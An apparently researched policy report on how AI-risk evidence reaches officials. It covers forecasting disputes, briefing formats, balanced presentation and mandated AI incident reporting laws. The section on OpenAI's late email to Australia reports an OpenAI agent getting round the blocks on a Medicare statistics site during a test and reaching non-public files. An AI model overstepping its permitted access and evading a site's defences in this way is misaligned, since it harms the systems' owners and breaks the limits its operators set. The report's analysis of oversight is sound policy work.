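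The two groups also began from different views of history. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Neither comparison is obviously unreasonable. The sceptics also distrusted arguments with many steps. A commenter on the institute's summary replied that predicting something unprecedented takes more steps because it requires explaining why history is a poor guide. Koçak and colleagues found that pessimistic conclusions rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones, with averages of 5.9 and 5.5.

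In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 169 people on AI and other threats to humanity. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. Their past accuracy therefore gives neither group a reason to defer to the other, and accuracy on such short-term questions may not carry over to forecasts about the year 2100.

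Some evidence does suggest bias, or at least social influence. Both groups in the 2023 project said that seeing their peers change their minds about AI risk would be highly informative. That can be sensible, because well-informed peers may have noticed something important, but it could also mean that people are reluctant to leave their group. Another commenter argued that worried specialists have more to lose by changing their minds, since their work matters enormously if they are right, while superforecasters could raise their estimates to 2 or 3 per cent without losing much. But superforecasters also have an interest in the outcome, because they have reputations for accuracy to protect.

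A better test is whether people change their estimates after seeing evidence they had said would change them. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a real-world demonstration of the general kind the sceptics had asked for, although it involved hacking rather than the self-copying named in their question. The institute's 2026 risk survey had closed a month earlier, so it doesn't show how anyone responded to the attack.

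## How the format of a briefing changes what is absorbed

People who brief a minister can choose how long the document is, who delivers it, how it presents the figures and how much space it gives to opposing views. Researchers have tested several of these choices on working officials, mostly using evidence on subjects such as child welfare and public health. Few of these trials recorded whether the evidence was unwelcome to the officials who received it, so their results apply only partly to AI risk.

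### Short emails

Most American state policymakers say they are more likely to skim information than to read a full report. Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, tested the effects of short documents during the Covid-19 pandemic. Over about a year, they sent up to 75 emails to each of 3,034 state legislators on health committees, and to their staff. Each email linked to a one- or two-page fact sheet on a subject such as mask wearing or drug use. The email was sent in a researcher's name, explained why the subject mattered at the time and offered to answer questions. Another 1,016 legislators received no emails.

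Legislators on the mailing list published 24 per cent more social media posts that mentioned Covid-19 and used research language, with a plausible range from 4 to 48 per cent. The team estimates that the emails produced 789 extra posts over 16 months, or about one for every four legislators. Seventy per cent of legislators published no such posts.

The researchers counted posts by searching for about 200 phrases, such as "data shows", and didn't check whether the posts were accurate. A legislator could use one of these phrases to introduce a false claim or to defend a view he already held. The trial also didn't measure how many people opened the fact sheets. The comparison group received nothing, so the trial can't show whether a two-page document works better than a twenty-page one.

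Scott and colleagues cite other trials in which legislators were more likely to open research emails that used emotional or threatening language, gave economic figures for their own state, or mentioned the legislator or state. Threatening language suits a warning about AI much better than it suits a reassuring finding. If every institute wrote its subject lines to get the most opens, legislators might read more warnings than reassurances, whatever the balance of the evidence.

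### Answering an office's own questions

*Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (Crowley, Scott and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2019 randomised trial with 96 congressional offices that tested letting recipients choose the subject, rather than the sender choosing it as in an email. Staff from the Research-to-Policy Collaboration met people in each office assigned to the programme and asked what they needed to know about children and families. The programme then matched the office with a team of researchers, who met its staff and could later write briefs, testify or comment on draft bills. Offices in the comparison group received publicly available research materials.

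About six months later, staff in the programme's offices valued research for understanding issues 7 per cent more highly than the comparison group did. The groups didn't clearly differ in how much they valued it for shaping a specific policy, or for defending or attacking an existing proposal.

The programme's offices were also more likely to introduce a bill on children or families that mentioned research. Crowley and colleagues write that 23.3 per cent more of them did so, but do not make clear whether this is a ratio or a difference in percentage points. About 65 per cent of all the offices introduced such a bill, so if the two groups were the same size, the shares were either 72 and 58 per cent or 77 and 54 per cent. The coders counted any reference to research, including a call for a new study, so an office could introduce a qualifying bill without having changed its mind about anything.

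In an earlier pilot of the programme, ten congressional offices made 79 requests for briefs, speakers, policy analysis and other evidence, according to *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*. Congressional staff evidently want research when it answers their own questions. But an office that picks the questions can avoid unwelcome subjects without declining a report. For example, a legislator who thinks the dangers of AI are exaggerated could ask only about AI in schools, and one who is alarmed could ask only about accidents.

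### Comparing options side by side

A document's layout can affect how an official weighs its contents. In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2022) asked 191 employees of 22 US government agencies for the highest cost at which they would support funding each of six invented programmes. Each description stated how many people the programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether it improved the outcome that ultimately mattered or only an intermediate one.

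Toma and Bell measured how strongly these values responded to a programme's impact by estimating an elasticity:

ratio of values = (ratio of impacts)^elasticity

The employees' elasticity was 0.33, so they would have paid only about 1.6 times as much for a programme with four times the impact. With an elasticity of 1, they would have paid four times as much.

Toma and Bell tested two aids. One showed two similar programmes on the same screen, because people who can compare options give more weight to features that are hard to judge. The other was a calculator that converted a programme's total cost into a yearly cost per person affected. They also ran the experiment with 500 members of the American public. The table gives the elasticity for each group, with the public's figures taken from the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?*.

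| How the programmes appeared | Government employees | Public |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Side by side | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| With the calculator | 0.53 | 0.38 |

With the side-by-side layout, the employees would have paid about 2.3 times as much for four times the impact. Giving members of the public both aids at once had roughly twice the effect of giving them one.

The calculator gave the employees no new information. Suppose a minister can spend $2 million to protect 50 hospitals from AI-assisted cyberattacks for one year, or $6 million to protect 100 hospitals for three years. The first plan costs $40,000 per hospital per year and the second costs $20,000, although the first has the lower total. She could calculate this from the figures she has, but she may not if she is busy.

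An official can have good reasons to respond weakly to a programme's impact, such as a limited budget. But the aids made a difference, so preferences can't explain all of the weak response. The programmes were hypothetical, and the Office of Evaluation Sciences reports in *Understanding and Improving How Policymakers Respond to Program Impact* that only 13 per cent of the 1,469 employees it contacted took part. Those who did were probably more interested in evidence than their colleagues.

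The experiment also did not test whether a better layout helps when the answer is unwelcome. The Danish councillors saw figures for two schools side by side and still misread them, probably in part because they had to work out the percentages themselves. A briefing that compares two AI policies should therefore give the percentages as well as show the policies side by side.

### Teaching officials to judge evidence

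A course can affect how an official weighs later reports. Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021), in *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, tested one at an elite academy in Pakistan, where about 200 of 15,000 candidates win a place each year. The trainees were new entrants. The paper calls them deputy ministers, while the World Bank's *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?* calls them civil servants.

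Each trainee received by lottery either a self-help book or an introduction to econometrics, the use of statistics to study economic questions such as whether a policy caused a result. Both groups watched lectures by an author of their book, wrote essays about it and discussed it online, and the best essays won prizes. The workshop counted for 5 per cent of the academy's graduation requirements, so the trainees had a reason to do the work.

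The researchers then asked the trainees how much they thought treating schoolchildren for parasitic worms would improve the children's prospects as adults. They also asked them to choose between funding that treatment and funding school computer labs, a choice the government faced at the time. The trainees then read a summary of a randomised trial that had found a 13 per cent gain from deworming, and answered again. Among those trained in econometrics, the share choosing deworming rose from 40 to 80 per cent. Trainees who had read the self-help book didn't respond this way, and some moved their estimates away from the trial's result or past it.

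Only trained officials who had expected a gain below 13 per cent changed their choice. Those who had expected a larger gain did not, but this need not show bias, because someone who expected 20 per cent and learns that the figure is 13 may still prefer deworming to computer labs. The training helped officials adopt a policy after good news about it, but the result doesn't show that it would help them drop a policy after bad news.

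The course also had lasting effects. Four to six months later, the trained officials scored between 0.5 and 0.8 standard deviations higher in national assessments of research methods and public policy. In a 2023 presentation on the same project, Mehmood, Chen and Naseer reported that a year after the training, they were twice as likely to recommend, in their official work, funding for policies backed by causal evidence. This is better evidence of retention than most briefing trials offer, although the officials retained a way of judging studies rather than a particular finding.

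The same training could lead officials to undervalue some evidence about AI. Trained officials were willing to spend four times as much public money as the others on randomised trials, but only half as much on correlational data. A randomised trial can show whether a chatbot helps novices in a laboratory, but nobody can randomly assign countries to lose control of an AI system, so evidence on that danger has to come from tests, incidents and argument. An official who had learned to trust only trials might take the laboratory result seriously and dismiss the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face.

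Few ministers would take such a course, but their advisers might. Officials who took the course wanted advice from senior bureaucrats as much as before, so it doesn't seem to have made them less willing to listen to colleagues.

### Correcting a one-sided picture

Politicians can also misjudge public opinion because they hear from an unrepresentative group. Pereira (2021), in *Understanding and Reducing Biases in Elite Beliefs About the Electorate*, found that Swedish members of parliament were about 12 percentage points less likely to judge majority opinion correctly when white-collar voters disagreed with the majority. The members also tended to overestimate support for policies they favoured.

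Pereira then tried to correct such errors among 2,917 local officials in Switzerland. Two weeks before a pair of national referendums in November 2018, the officials predicted how their own municipality would vote. One proposal would have put the Swiss constitution above international treaties, and the other would have paid farmers to keep animals with horns. Before predicting, some officials guessed the size of certain groups in their municipality, such as foreign-born citizens or supporters of a particular party, and then saw the official figures.

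On the treaty proposal, officials who had seen the figures were 6.4 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to identify the majority view. On the horned-cow proposal, the gain was about 3 points, which could have been due to chance. Across both votes, the gain was 5 points, from a baseline of roughly 72 per cent.

Another group of officials saw the figures and also read a warning that people tend to assume others share their preferences. The warning made them less likely to overestimate support for policies they liked, but it didn't make their predictions more accurate. A warning about bias at the top of an AI briefing may likewise fail to make ministers' judgments more accurate.

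The American legislators who saw free polling results showed no such gain, but they were tested at least two weeks later. The Swiss officials saw their figures in a survey they had already opened, and used them minutes later. Pereira's study therefore provides evidence about how officials weigh information they have just seen, but it did not test whether they would open a briefing or remember what it said.

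A briefing on AI could use the same method. It might ask a minister to guess what probability the median expert gives to AI causing a deadly or very costly event by 2050, and then tell her the answer from the 2026 forecasting survey (62 per cent). An unworried minister might guess 10 per cent and an alarmed one 95. Both would learn that they had misjudged expert opinion, without having to listen to an argument from the other side.

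### When to give both sides

Pereira showed officials facts about voters, not arguments for two positions. Research on persuasion suggests that including opposing arguments can help a message's effect last. In an experiment published in 1953, the psychologists Arthur Lumsdaine and Irving Janis played students a radio programme arguing that the Soviet Union would need at least five years to produce atomic bombs in large numbers. One version gave only supporting arguments, and the other also mentioned opposing ones. A week later, some of the students heard a second programme that argued the opposite.

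Among students who didn't hear the second, opposing programme, the two versions worked about equally well. The net shift towards the conclusion was 64 per cent for the one-sided version and 69 per cent for the two-sided one. Among those who did hear it, the net shift was 2 per cent for the one-sided version and 61 per cent for the two-sided one. A minister who has heard a safety campaign's case may meet an AI company's lobbyists the following week, so a briefing that leaves out the lobbyists' best arguments could lose its effect quickly.

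In a 1999 meta-analysis, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe found that messages that raised and refuted opposing arguments were slightly more persuasive than one-sided messages, while messages that raised opposing arguments without refuting them were slightly less persuasive. A balanced briefing that refutes neither side may therefore change fewer minds than an advocate's memo, though this is not a flaw if the evidence is divided.

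The main objection to balanced briefings is that giving two views equal space can misrepresent how strong the evidence is for each. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied articles on global warming in leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Just over half gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that it was entirely natural, although climate scientists overwhelmingly held the first view.

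A briefing can reply to this objection by stating the weight of the evidence for each side. Bayes' rule shows what is at stake. Suppose a minister gives a claim a 50 per cent chance, or odds of 1. The evidence for it has a likelihood ratio of 8, and the evidence against it has a ratio of 1/2:

1 × 8 × 1/2 = 4, or an 80 per cent chance

If a briefing gives each side a page but doesn't indicate how strong each case is, a reader who starts at 50 per cent may assume that the two sides cancel out and keep the same estimate.

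Stating how many experts hold each view may not be enough. The psychologist Derek Koehler (2016) told people how many economists on an expert panel agreed or disagreed with various claims, and also showed some of them a comment from an economist on each side. Those who read the comments were worse at distinguishing the claims on which economists largely agreed from those on which they were divided. A vivid quotation from a single dissenter can evidently influence readers more than the count does, so when most experts agree, a briefing should give the minority view less space as well as report how few hold it.

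Experts often disagree about how much weight each view of AI risk deserves, so a briefing can report the spread of opinion. In the survey on human-caused outbreaks, for example, most respondents gave a low figure, but their estimates varied widely. A briefing that gave only the median would hide that variation, while two opposed essays of equal length would hide how much the respondents agreed.

### One assessment at several lengths

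*International AI Safety Report 2026* is available in several lengths, so a reader can compare how each handles the same dispute. Bengio and colleagues published the full assessment in February 2026, with an executive summary and a longer summary for policymakers. They had released two short updates in October and November 2025 because AI was changing too quickly for an annual report to keep up.

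The executive summary covers the pace of progress to 2030 in a few sentences. Progress could slow or level off, for instance because developers run short of data or energy. It could also continue at its recent rate, or accelerate sharply if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. The full report adds the evidence behind these possibilities, such as trends in computing power and investment. The October update focused on what new models could already do and the November update on safeguards, so a minister who read only the updates would learn more about recent changes than about 2030.

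The summary calls all three paths plausible and gives no probabilities. A reader can therefore fill the gap with what she already believed. As a rough illustration, take the median expert's estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2100 (2 per cent with slow progress and 10 per cent with rapid), and suppose that slow and rapid progress are the only possibilities:

80 per cent chance of slow progress: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 per cent

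20 per cent chance of slow progress: 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.4 per cent

Two ministers could read the same summary, agree with every sentence and still form estimates that differ by more than a factor of two. The full report would give them more to argue about, but a minister short of time is less likely to open it.

Bengio and colleagues have a reasonable defence for leaving out the probabilities. If nobody has good grounds for a figure, printing one would encourage readers to be overconfident in it, as Vivalt and Coville found development officials were about rough results. A summary could still include a range of outside forecasts and show how much the forecasters disagreed.

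There appears to be no public data on how many ministers or legislators have opened any version. Officials in the governments that initiated the assessment probably received it, but as with the World Bank's reports, that is little evidence that they read it.

### Demonstrations and exercises

Officials can also watch a model at work. A live demonstration requires no reading, and it could help with weighing, because the sceptical forecasters in the 2023 project had asked for evidence of that kind. But the presenter chooses what the audience sees. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in only 5 per cent of attempts, someone who tries 20 times beforehand has a 64 per cent chance of recording at least one success to show:

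1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 per cent

A company can mislead in the same way by showing one request that its model refuses. In both cases the audience needs to know how many attempts the presenter made and how many succeeded.

Participants in a tabletop exercise play governments or companies responding to an unfolding crisis. This gives them an immediate use for information they might otherwise ignore, much as expecting a debate led people to choose more material from the other side. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues describe lessons from 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a game about competition to build advanced AI. The lessons come from the facilitators' observations, so they cover how people play, not whether the game changed anyone's estimate of the risk.

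The designer of an exercise also decides what can happen in it. If every scenario ends in disaster unless the players slow AI down, they may remember the ending as though it were evidence. An exercise meant to inform both worried and unworried officials could include some rounds in which the feared attack never comes and the precautions prove expensive.

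## Whether mandated reports make leaders absorb risk information

Unless the law requires a report, a company that finds a danger in its AI system can choose whether to tell the government. Mandated reporting removes that choice, but it does not necessarily make anyone read the report.

A complete reporting duty has five parts. Someone must write the report, deliver it to a named recipient and sign it, which makes a particular person answerable for its accuracy. The recipient must then read it and respond, by acting on it or explaining why not. Most laws require only the first two or three parts, all of which fall on the writer.

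The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is unusual in American financial law because it requires executives to review company reports. The chief executive and finance chief of a listed company must certify that they have reviewed each annual and quarterly report, and an executive who certifies a report knowing that it breaks the rules can go to prison. The three American state laws on frontier AI and the European Union's AI Act do not require chief executives to certify that they have read their companies' safety reports.

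### Who must read and answer under the AI rules

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and they put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. New York's RAISE Act, as rewritten by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), allows 72 hours. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also allows 72 hours. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

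| Rule | Who receives incident reports | Deadline | Must the recipient read them? | Must the recipient answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Yes | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Yes | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | the state emergency agency and the attorney general | 72 hours | Yes | No |
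| EU AI Act and code of practice | the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | Not stated | No |
| White House accord | no government recipient reported | none reported | No legal duty | No legal duty |

In the three states, the recipient "shall review" developers' incident reports. The laws set no deadline or level of scrutiny for the review, and they don't require a reply. The reviewers are civil servants or the attorney general's staff, so a governor or legislator may not hear about an individual report unless someone passes it on.

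The only report elected leaders are certain to receive is a yearly summary. California's first is due from January 2027, New York's from 2028 and Illinois's by 2029. New York's law names nine recipients: the governor, the leaders of both parties in each chamber, and the senior member from each party on two technology committees. Politicians will therefore get the same document whether or not they are worried about AI risk. They don't have to open it. The summary will also combine and anonymise the incidents, so a reader may not be able to tell which company was involved.

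The duty to review also leaves out some of the most useful information because it covers only the incident reports. Large developers must send the same state offices a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the models they use internally, normally every three months. Such a summary could reveal a danger before it harms anyone, whereas most reportable incidents involve harm that has already happened.

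From 2028, Illinois's law will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law's safety requirements, and the lead auditor must sign the results. The developer publishes a summary and sends a redacted copy of the report to the emergency agency and the attorney general, neither of whom has to review it. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a guide by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that neither of the other two laws requires an audit. California has since passed a separate law under which a state agency will designate independent organisations to assess new frontier models (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, 2026).

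Under laws in Illinois and California, staff can report dangers anonymously, and officers and directors see these disclosures every quarter. Davis Wright Tremaine presents this as an Illinois innovation, but California's law has almost identical wording. Quarterly sharing could get a warning past a manager who would rather suppress it, but neither law requires directors to discuss what they receive.

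The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets deadlines for the first report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Companies that sign the code also give the AI Office a report on each model's risks by the time they release it. The AI Office can demand documents and fine companies, but it doesn't have to respond to the reports it receives.

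The AI Act is stricter about "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to sort job applications. Once those rules apply, a national authority that learns of a serious incident will have to take appropriate measures within seven days, although the authority decides what is appropriate.

President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. According to press reports, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. A board committee could be a good group to receive bad news, because directors have power over the chief executive. But the accord has no legal force, so a director who ignored an auditor's warning would face no penalty under it. The White House had shared an earlier voluntary framework with a handful of companies in August. LaCasse reports that the White House had not published the framework's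 details by September, and that a nonprofit had sued to obtain them.

The state laws in California, New York and Illinois set penalties for developers who must file reports, but none for officials who don't read them. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report an incident, and New York and Illinois can fine repeat offenders up to $3 million.

### OpenAI's late email to Australia

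A security breach in Australia shows how much time can pass at each stage. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines for an internal test. It got round the blocks on a statistics website for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and reached non-public files. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

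OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. The last three periods in the table below overlap because they all start with the email.

| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | up to 55 days |
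| From that record to OpenAI's email | at least 29 days |
| From the email to someone reading it | almost 36 hours |
| From the email to the prime minister's office hearing of it | 9 days |
| From the email to the agency first asking OpenAI for details | 12 days |

Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government. The company said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It has since said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post based largely on the Guardian's reporting.

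A reporting deadline would have shortened only the second stage. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, so a 72-hour limit would have required it to tell the government by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did, and a 15-day limit by 27 August, 14 days earlier. Neither limit would have shortened the 55 days before 12 August, because OpenAI had not yet found the breach.

As written, the three state laws would probably not have applied. They share a narrow definition of a critical safety incident, which covers death or injury from loss of control of a model, or after someone steals or tampers with its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke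 this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The Medicare breach hurt nobody, and although the agent is known to have evaded Australia's defences, it is not known to have deceived OpenAI. Even if the laws had applied, OpenAI would have had to report to state officials in California, New York or Illinois, who don't have to tell foreign governments.

A law would therefore help Australia only if it defined incidents more broadly and included a duty to notify the victim. OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour on 16 September, six days after its email. The framework puts cases that affect a third party on a "Slow Track", with an initial notice as soon as possible, and leaves OpenAI to judge when that is.

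Shorter deadlines can also mean more false alarms for readers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company flags 100 suspected incidents a year and only five are real. Given 15 days to check, it might rule out 85 false alarms and report the other 15 cases, a third of them real. Given three days, it might report all 100, with only one in 20 real. An official who kept finding false alarms would have good reason to take the next report less seriously. All three states let a developer amend its first report, so it can warn officials before it has all the facts, but this doesn't reduce the number of reports.

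The choice of recipient mattered in Australia as well. OpenAI wrote to a public inbox for reporting security flaws to Services Australia, the agency that runs the website. Staff checked the inbox once a day, and the minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, said it was prone to hoaxes. Staff opened the email at their next daily check, so nobody seems to have avoided it because of its contents. They then spent days confirming the flaw and telling their managers before the prime minister's office heard. Richard Marles, who was acting prime minister for part of September, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that month and said Altman had not mentioned the breach.

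Once ministers knew, they set up a taskforce, asked whether OpenAI had committed a crime and used the case to argue for an AI safety law in 2027. Their staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready, so ministers may have been responding to the prospect of publicity as much as to the report.

### Making politicians justify their reading

Lawmakers could go further and require a minister to follow the advice in each warning or explain why not. Such "comply or explain" rules are based on the assumption that people read more carefully when they have to give reasons. The closest experimental test suggests that elected politicians may use the extra care to defend what they already believe.

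Christensen and Moynihan (2020), in *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, showed Danish city councillors and members of the public a table of invented figures on two providers of elderly care. As in the earlier Danish experiments on schools and roads, participants had to work out from raw counts which provider had satisfied a larger share of its users (83 per cent against about 75). The results below come from participants who saw the providers labelled "municipal" and "private".

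The researchers told some participants in advance that they would have to write a short argument for their answer, which they could use in a discussion with someone who thought the other provider was better. The table shows the estimated share of correct answers among people whose political views conflicted most with the right answer and among those whose views agreed most with it.

| | Right answer least welcome | Right answer most welcome | Gap (percentage points) |
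|---|---|---|---|
| Councillors, no argument required | 57% | 92% | 35 |
| Councillors, argument required | 44% | 98% | 54 |
| Public, no argument required | 32% | 83% | 51 |
| Public, argument required | 47% | 81% | 34 |

Requiring councillors to write an argument barely changed how many got the answer right overall, because they became better at identifying welcome results but worse at identifying unwelcome ones. The same requirement made members of the public less biased and somewhat more accurate.

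The evidence that the public improved is weak. The improvement falls just short of statistical significance, and is indistinguishable from noise when the researchers include people who failed an attention check. The councillors' result is barely significant. The evidence for a difference between the two groups is stronger, because the difference holds after the researchers account for age, sex and education, and whether or not they include the inattentive participants.

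Christensen and Moynihan tested in a second experiment whether people who must justify an answer put in more effort. They asked 718 councillors and 1,063 members of the public to compare a public and a private school by clicking on ten boxes, each revealing one piece of performance data. Councillors who had to write an argument kept the boxes open for an average of 29.3 seconds, compared with 24.3 for the others. For the public, the averages were 16.5 and 14.4 seconds. Neither group opened more boxes when they had to write an argument, but about three-quarters of participants opened all ten anyway.

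A duty to explain may therefore increase both reading time and bias. The experiments can't confirm that both happen in the same person, because the first did not measure reading time and the second did not test for bias. Regulators still have reason not to treat the time a minister spends on a report as proof that the minister weighed it fairly.

Christensen and Moynihan suspect that politicians learn this habit on the job, since voters and rivals punish them for inconsistency. When they split the councillors by experience, they found the increase in bias among the 352 who had served at least five years but not among the 226 who had been elected a year earlier. The estimates are so imprecise that the difference could easily be chance, but the councillors' written arguments also fit this explanation. Experienced councillors cited the satisfaction figures when they liked them, and more often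 wrote about local conditions that the table did not cover, such as fairness or staff training, when they didn't.

The councillors were also asked what they would emphasise "to persuade the other person" that they were right, which invited them to argue like advocates. The figures were invented, and a wrong answer had no consequences for them. Nobody has tested whether politicians would treat evidence more fairly if they had to state the best evidence against their own decisions.

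### When accountability improves judgement

Much of the optimism about making people explain themselves comes from research on people who are not politicians. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this work and concluded that accountability produces careful, self-critical thinking only when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience must also be well informed, care about accuracy and sound reasoning rather than a particular result, and have a legitimate reason to ask.

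People who know what their audience thinks tend to move towards its view without much thought. If they have already committed to a position, they look for arguments that support it. In a 1989 experiment by Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger, people who had to justify their political views thought about the issues in less complex ways if they had already stated those views.

The Danish councillors met few of these conditions. They knew about the writing task before they saw the table, but most had formed a view of private care long before that, and they knew what their imagined opponent believed. A minister who must reply to a warning about AI will often be in the same position, because she has already made speeches on the subject and the advisers who sent the warning have published their views.

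Politicians do respond to some kinds of accountability. For *The Effect of Fact-Checking on Elites* (2015), Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler sent letters to American state legislators warning that false statements could damage their reputations and chances of re-election. Legislators who got the letters were less likely to receive a bad rating from fact-checkers afterwards. Fact-checkers care about accuracy, which is one of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. But the study measured what legislators said in public, so some may have become more cautious without changing their beliefs.

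A comply-or-explain rule in American transport policy fits the conditions better than the Danish task did. The Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to reply in writing to a recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. The reply must say whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and give reasons for any refusal. The board is expert and independent, and it can publish the exchange. By its own count, the bodies it advises have adopted about four in five of its recommendations. No one knows how many they would have adopted without having to reply. A recommendation to fix a faulty part is also less political than one to delay an AI model.

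Explanations can also become a formality. Listed companies in Britain must follow a code of corporate governance or explain why they have not. Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud studied 245 of these companies in *Corporate Governance in the UK* (2010) and found that those that departed from the code often gave standard, uninformative reasons. Shareholders rarely objected. If a minister gave an AI adviser's warnings a stock reply each year, there would be a record that the warnings were delivered and answered, but little evidence that the minister had thought about them.

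### Reports that Congress ordered

The US Congress has required reports from government agencies for more than two centuries, but its members have no general duty to read them. David Fahrenthold's *Unrequired Reading* (Washington Post, 2014) found that Congress was expecting 4,291 reports that year from 466 agencies and non-profit bodies, or about 17 every working day. No legislator could read them all, and the total grows because adding a reporting duty to a bill is easier than finding and repealing an old one.

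In 1995 Congress passed a law that ended hundreds of regular reports unless someone acted to save them. The Federal Reserve's twice-yearly report on monetary policy, which the Fed chair presents to committees in both chambers, was among those that lapsed in 2000. Alan Greenspan, then the chair, kept appearing anyway, and Congress restored the requirement within months. Legislators evidently valued a report that came with a chance to question its author in public, though it is less clear whether they valued it for the information or for the television coverage.

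Reports may also be useful even if nobody reads them on arrival. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared two ways for legislators to supervise agencies. Legislators can look for problems themselves, like police on patrol, or wait for interest groups and citizens to sound a "fire alarm". McCubbins and Schwartz argued that waiting is often the better use of legislators' time. On this view, a report can stay in a file until an accident gives someone a reason to read it. But that may be too late if the first accident is a catastrophe. This approach also depends on outsiders noticing problems, which is difficult when reports about AI incidents are confidential.

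The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider make a broader case against mandated disclosure in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). They argue that disclosure works only if lawmakers choose the right information, the discloser presents it well, and the recipient reads it, understands it and uses it to decide better. Each step often fails. Lawmakers keep adding disclosures because they cost the government little and offend almost nobody, and each new one leaves readers less attention for the others.

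Ben-Shahar and Schneider's strongest evidence concerns consumers. For *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence agreement, and most of those left too quickly to have read much of it. Unlike a shopper, an official in an emergency agency reads reports as part of her job and can ask an expert for help. But Ben-Shahar and Schneider's point that disclosures accumulate still applies to her. A developer that operates in California, New York and Illinois could owe each state a risk summary every quarter, in addition to its reports to the EU.

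### Disclosure that changed the discloser

A report can do some good even if its official recipient never opens it, because the company that has to write it may change its behaviour. A study of American mines gives unusually clear evidence of this. In 2010 Congress ordered publicly traded mine owners to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The government's mine safety agency already published those records on its website, so the law only made them more visible to investors.

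Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett studied the law's effect in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (2017). They compared how safety changed at mines owned by listed companies and at other mines, which the law did not affect. This comparison removes the effect of anything that made all mines safer at the time, such as tougher inspections.

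effect of the law = change at mines with listed owners − change at other mines

Citations for safety violations fell by 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent. The extra safety seems to have lowered output per hour of work, which fell by about 0.9 per cent. Mine operators report injuries themselves and could have hidden some, but government inspectors issue the citations. The fall in both makes it more likely that the mines really became safer.

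The study provides little evidence about how much anyone learned. Executives may have paid closer attention to safety because the figures now appeared in a document they had to certify, or investors may have pressured them. Both explanations depend on an audience that could reward or punish the company. A confidential report to California's Office of Emergency Services has no such audience, so its effect on the developer may be weaker. The mining rule most resembles the public requirements in the AI laws, such as the risk summaries that developers must publish with a new model and, from 2028, the audit findings in Illinois.

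AI developers also have more control than mine owners do over what there is to report. Inspectors visit mines and count violations whether or not the owner wants to know about them, while AI developers mostly run their own tests. A duty to disclose dangerous results gives developers another reason not to look for them, as legal liability can. Serious mining injuries are also frequent enough for investors to compare companies, but catastrophes caused by AI will hopefully be too rare for that.

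### What has happened to AI reports so far

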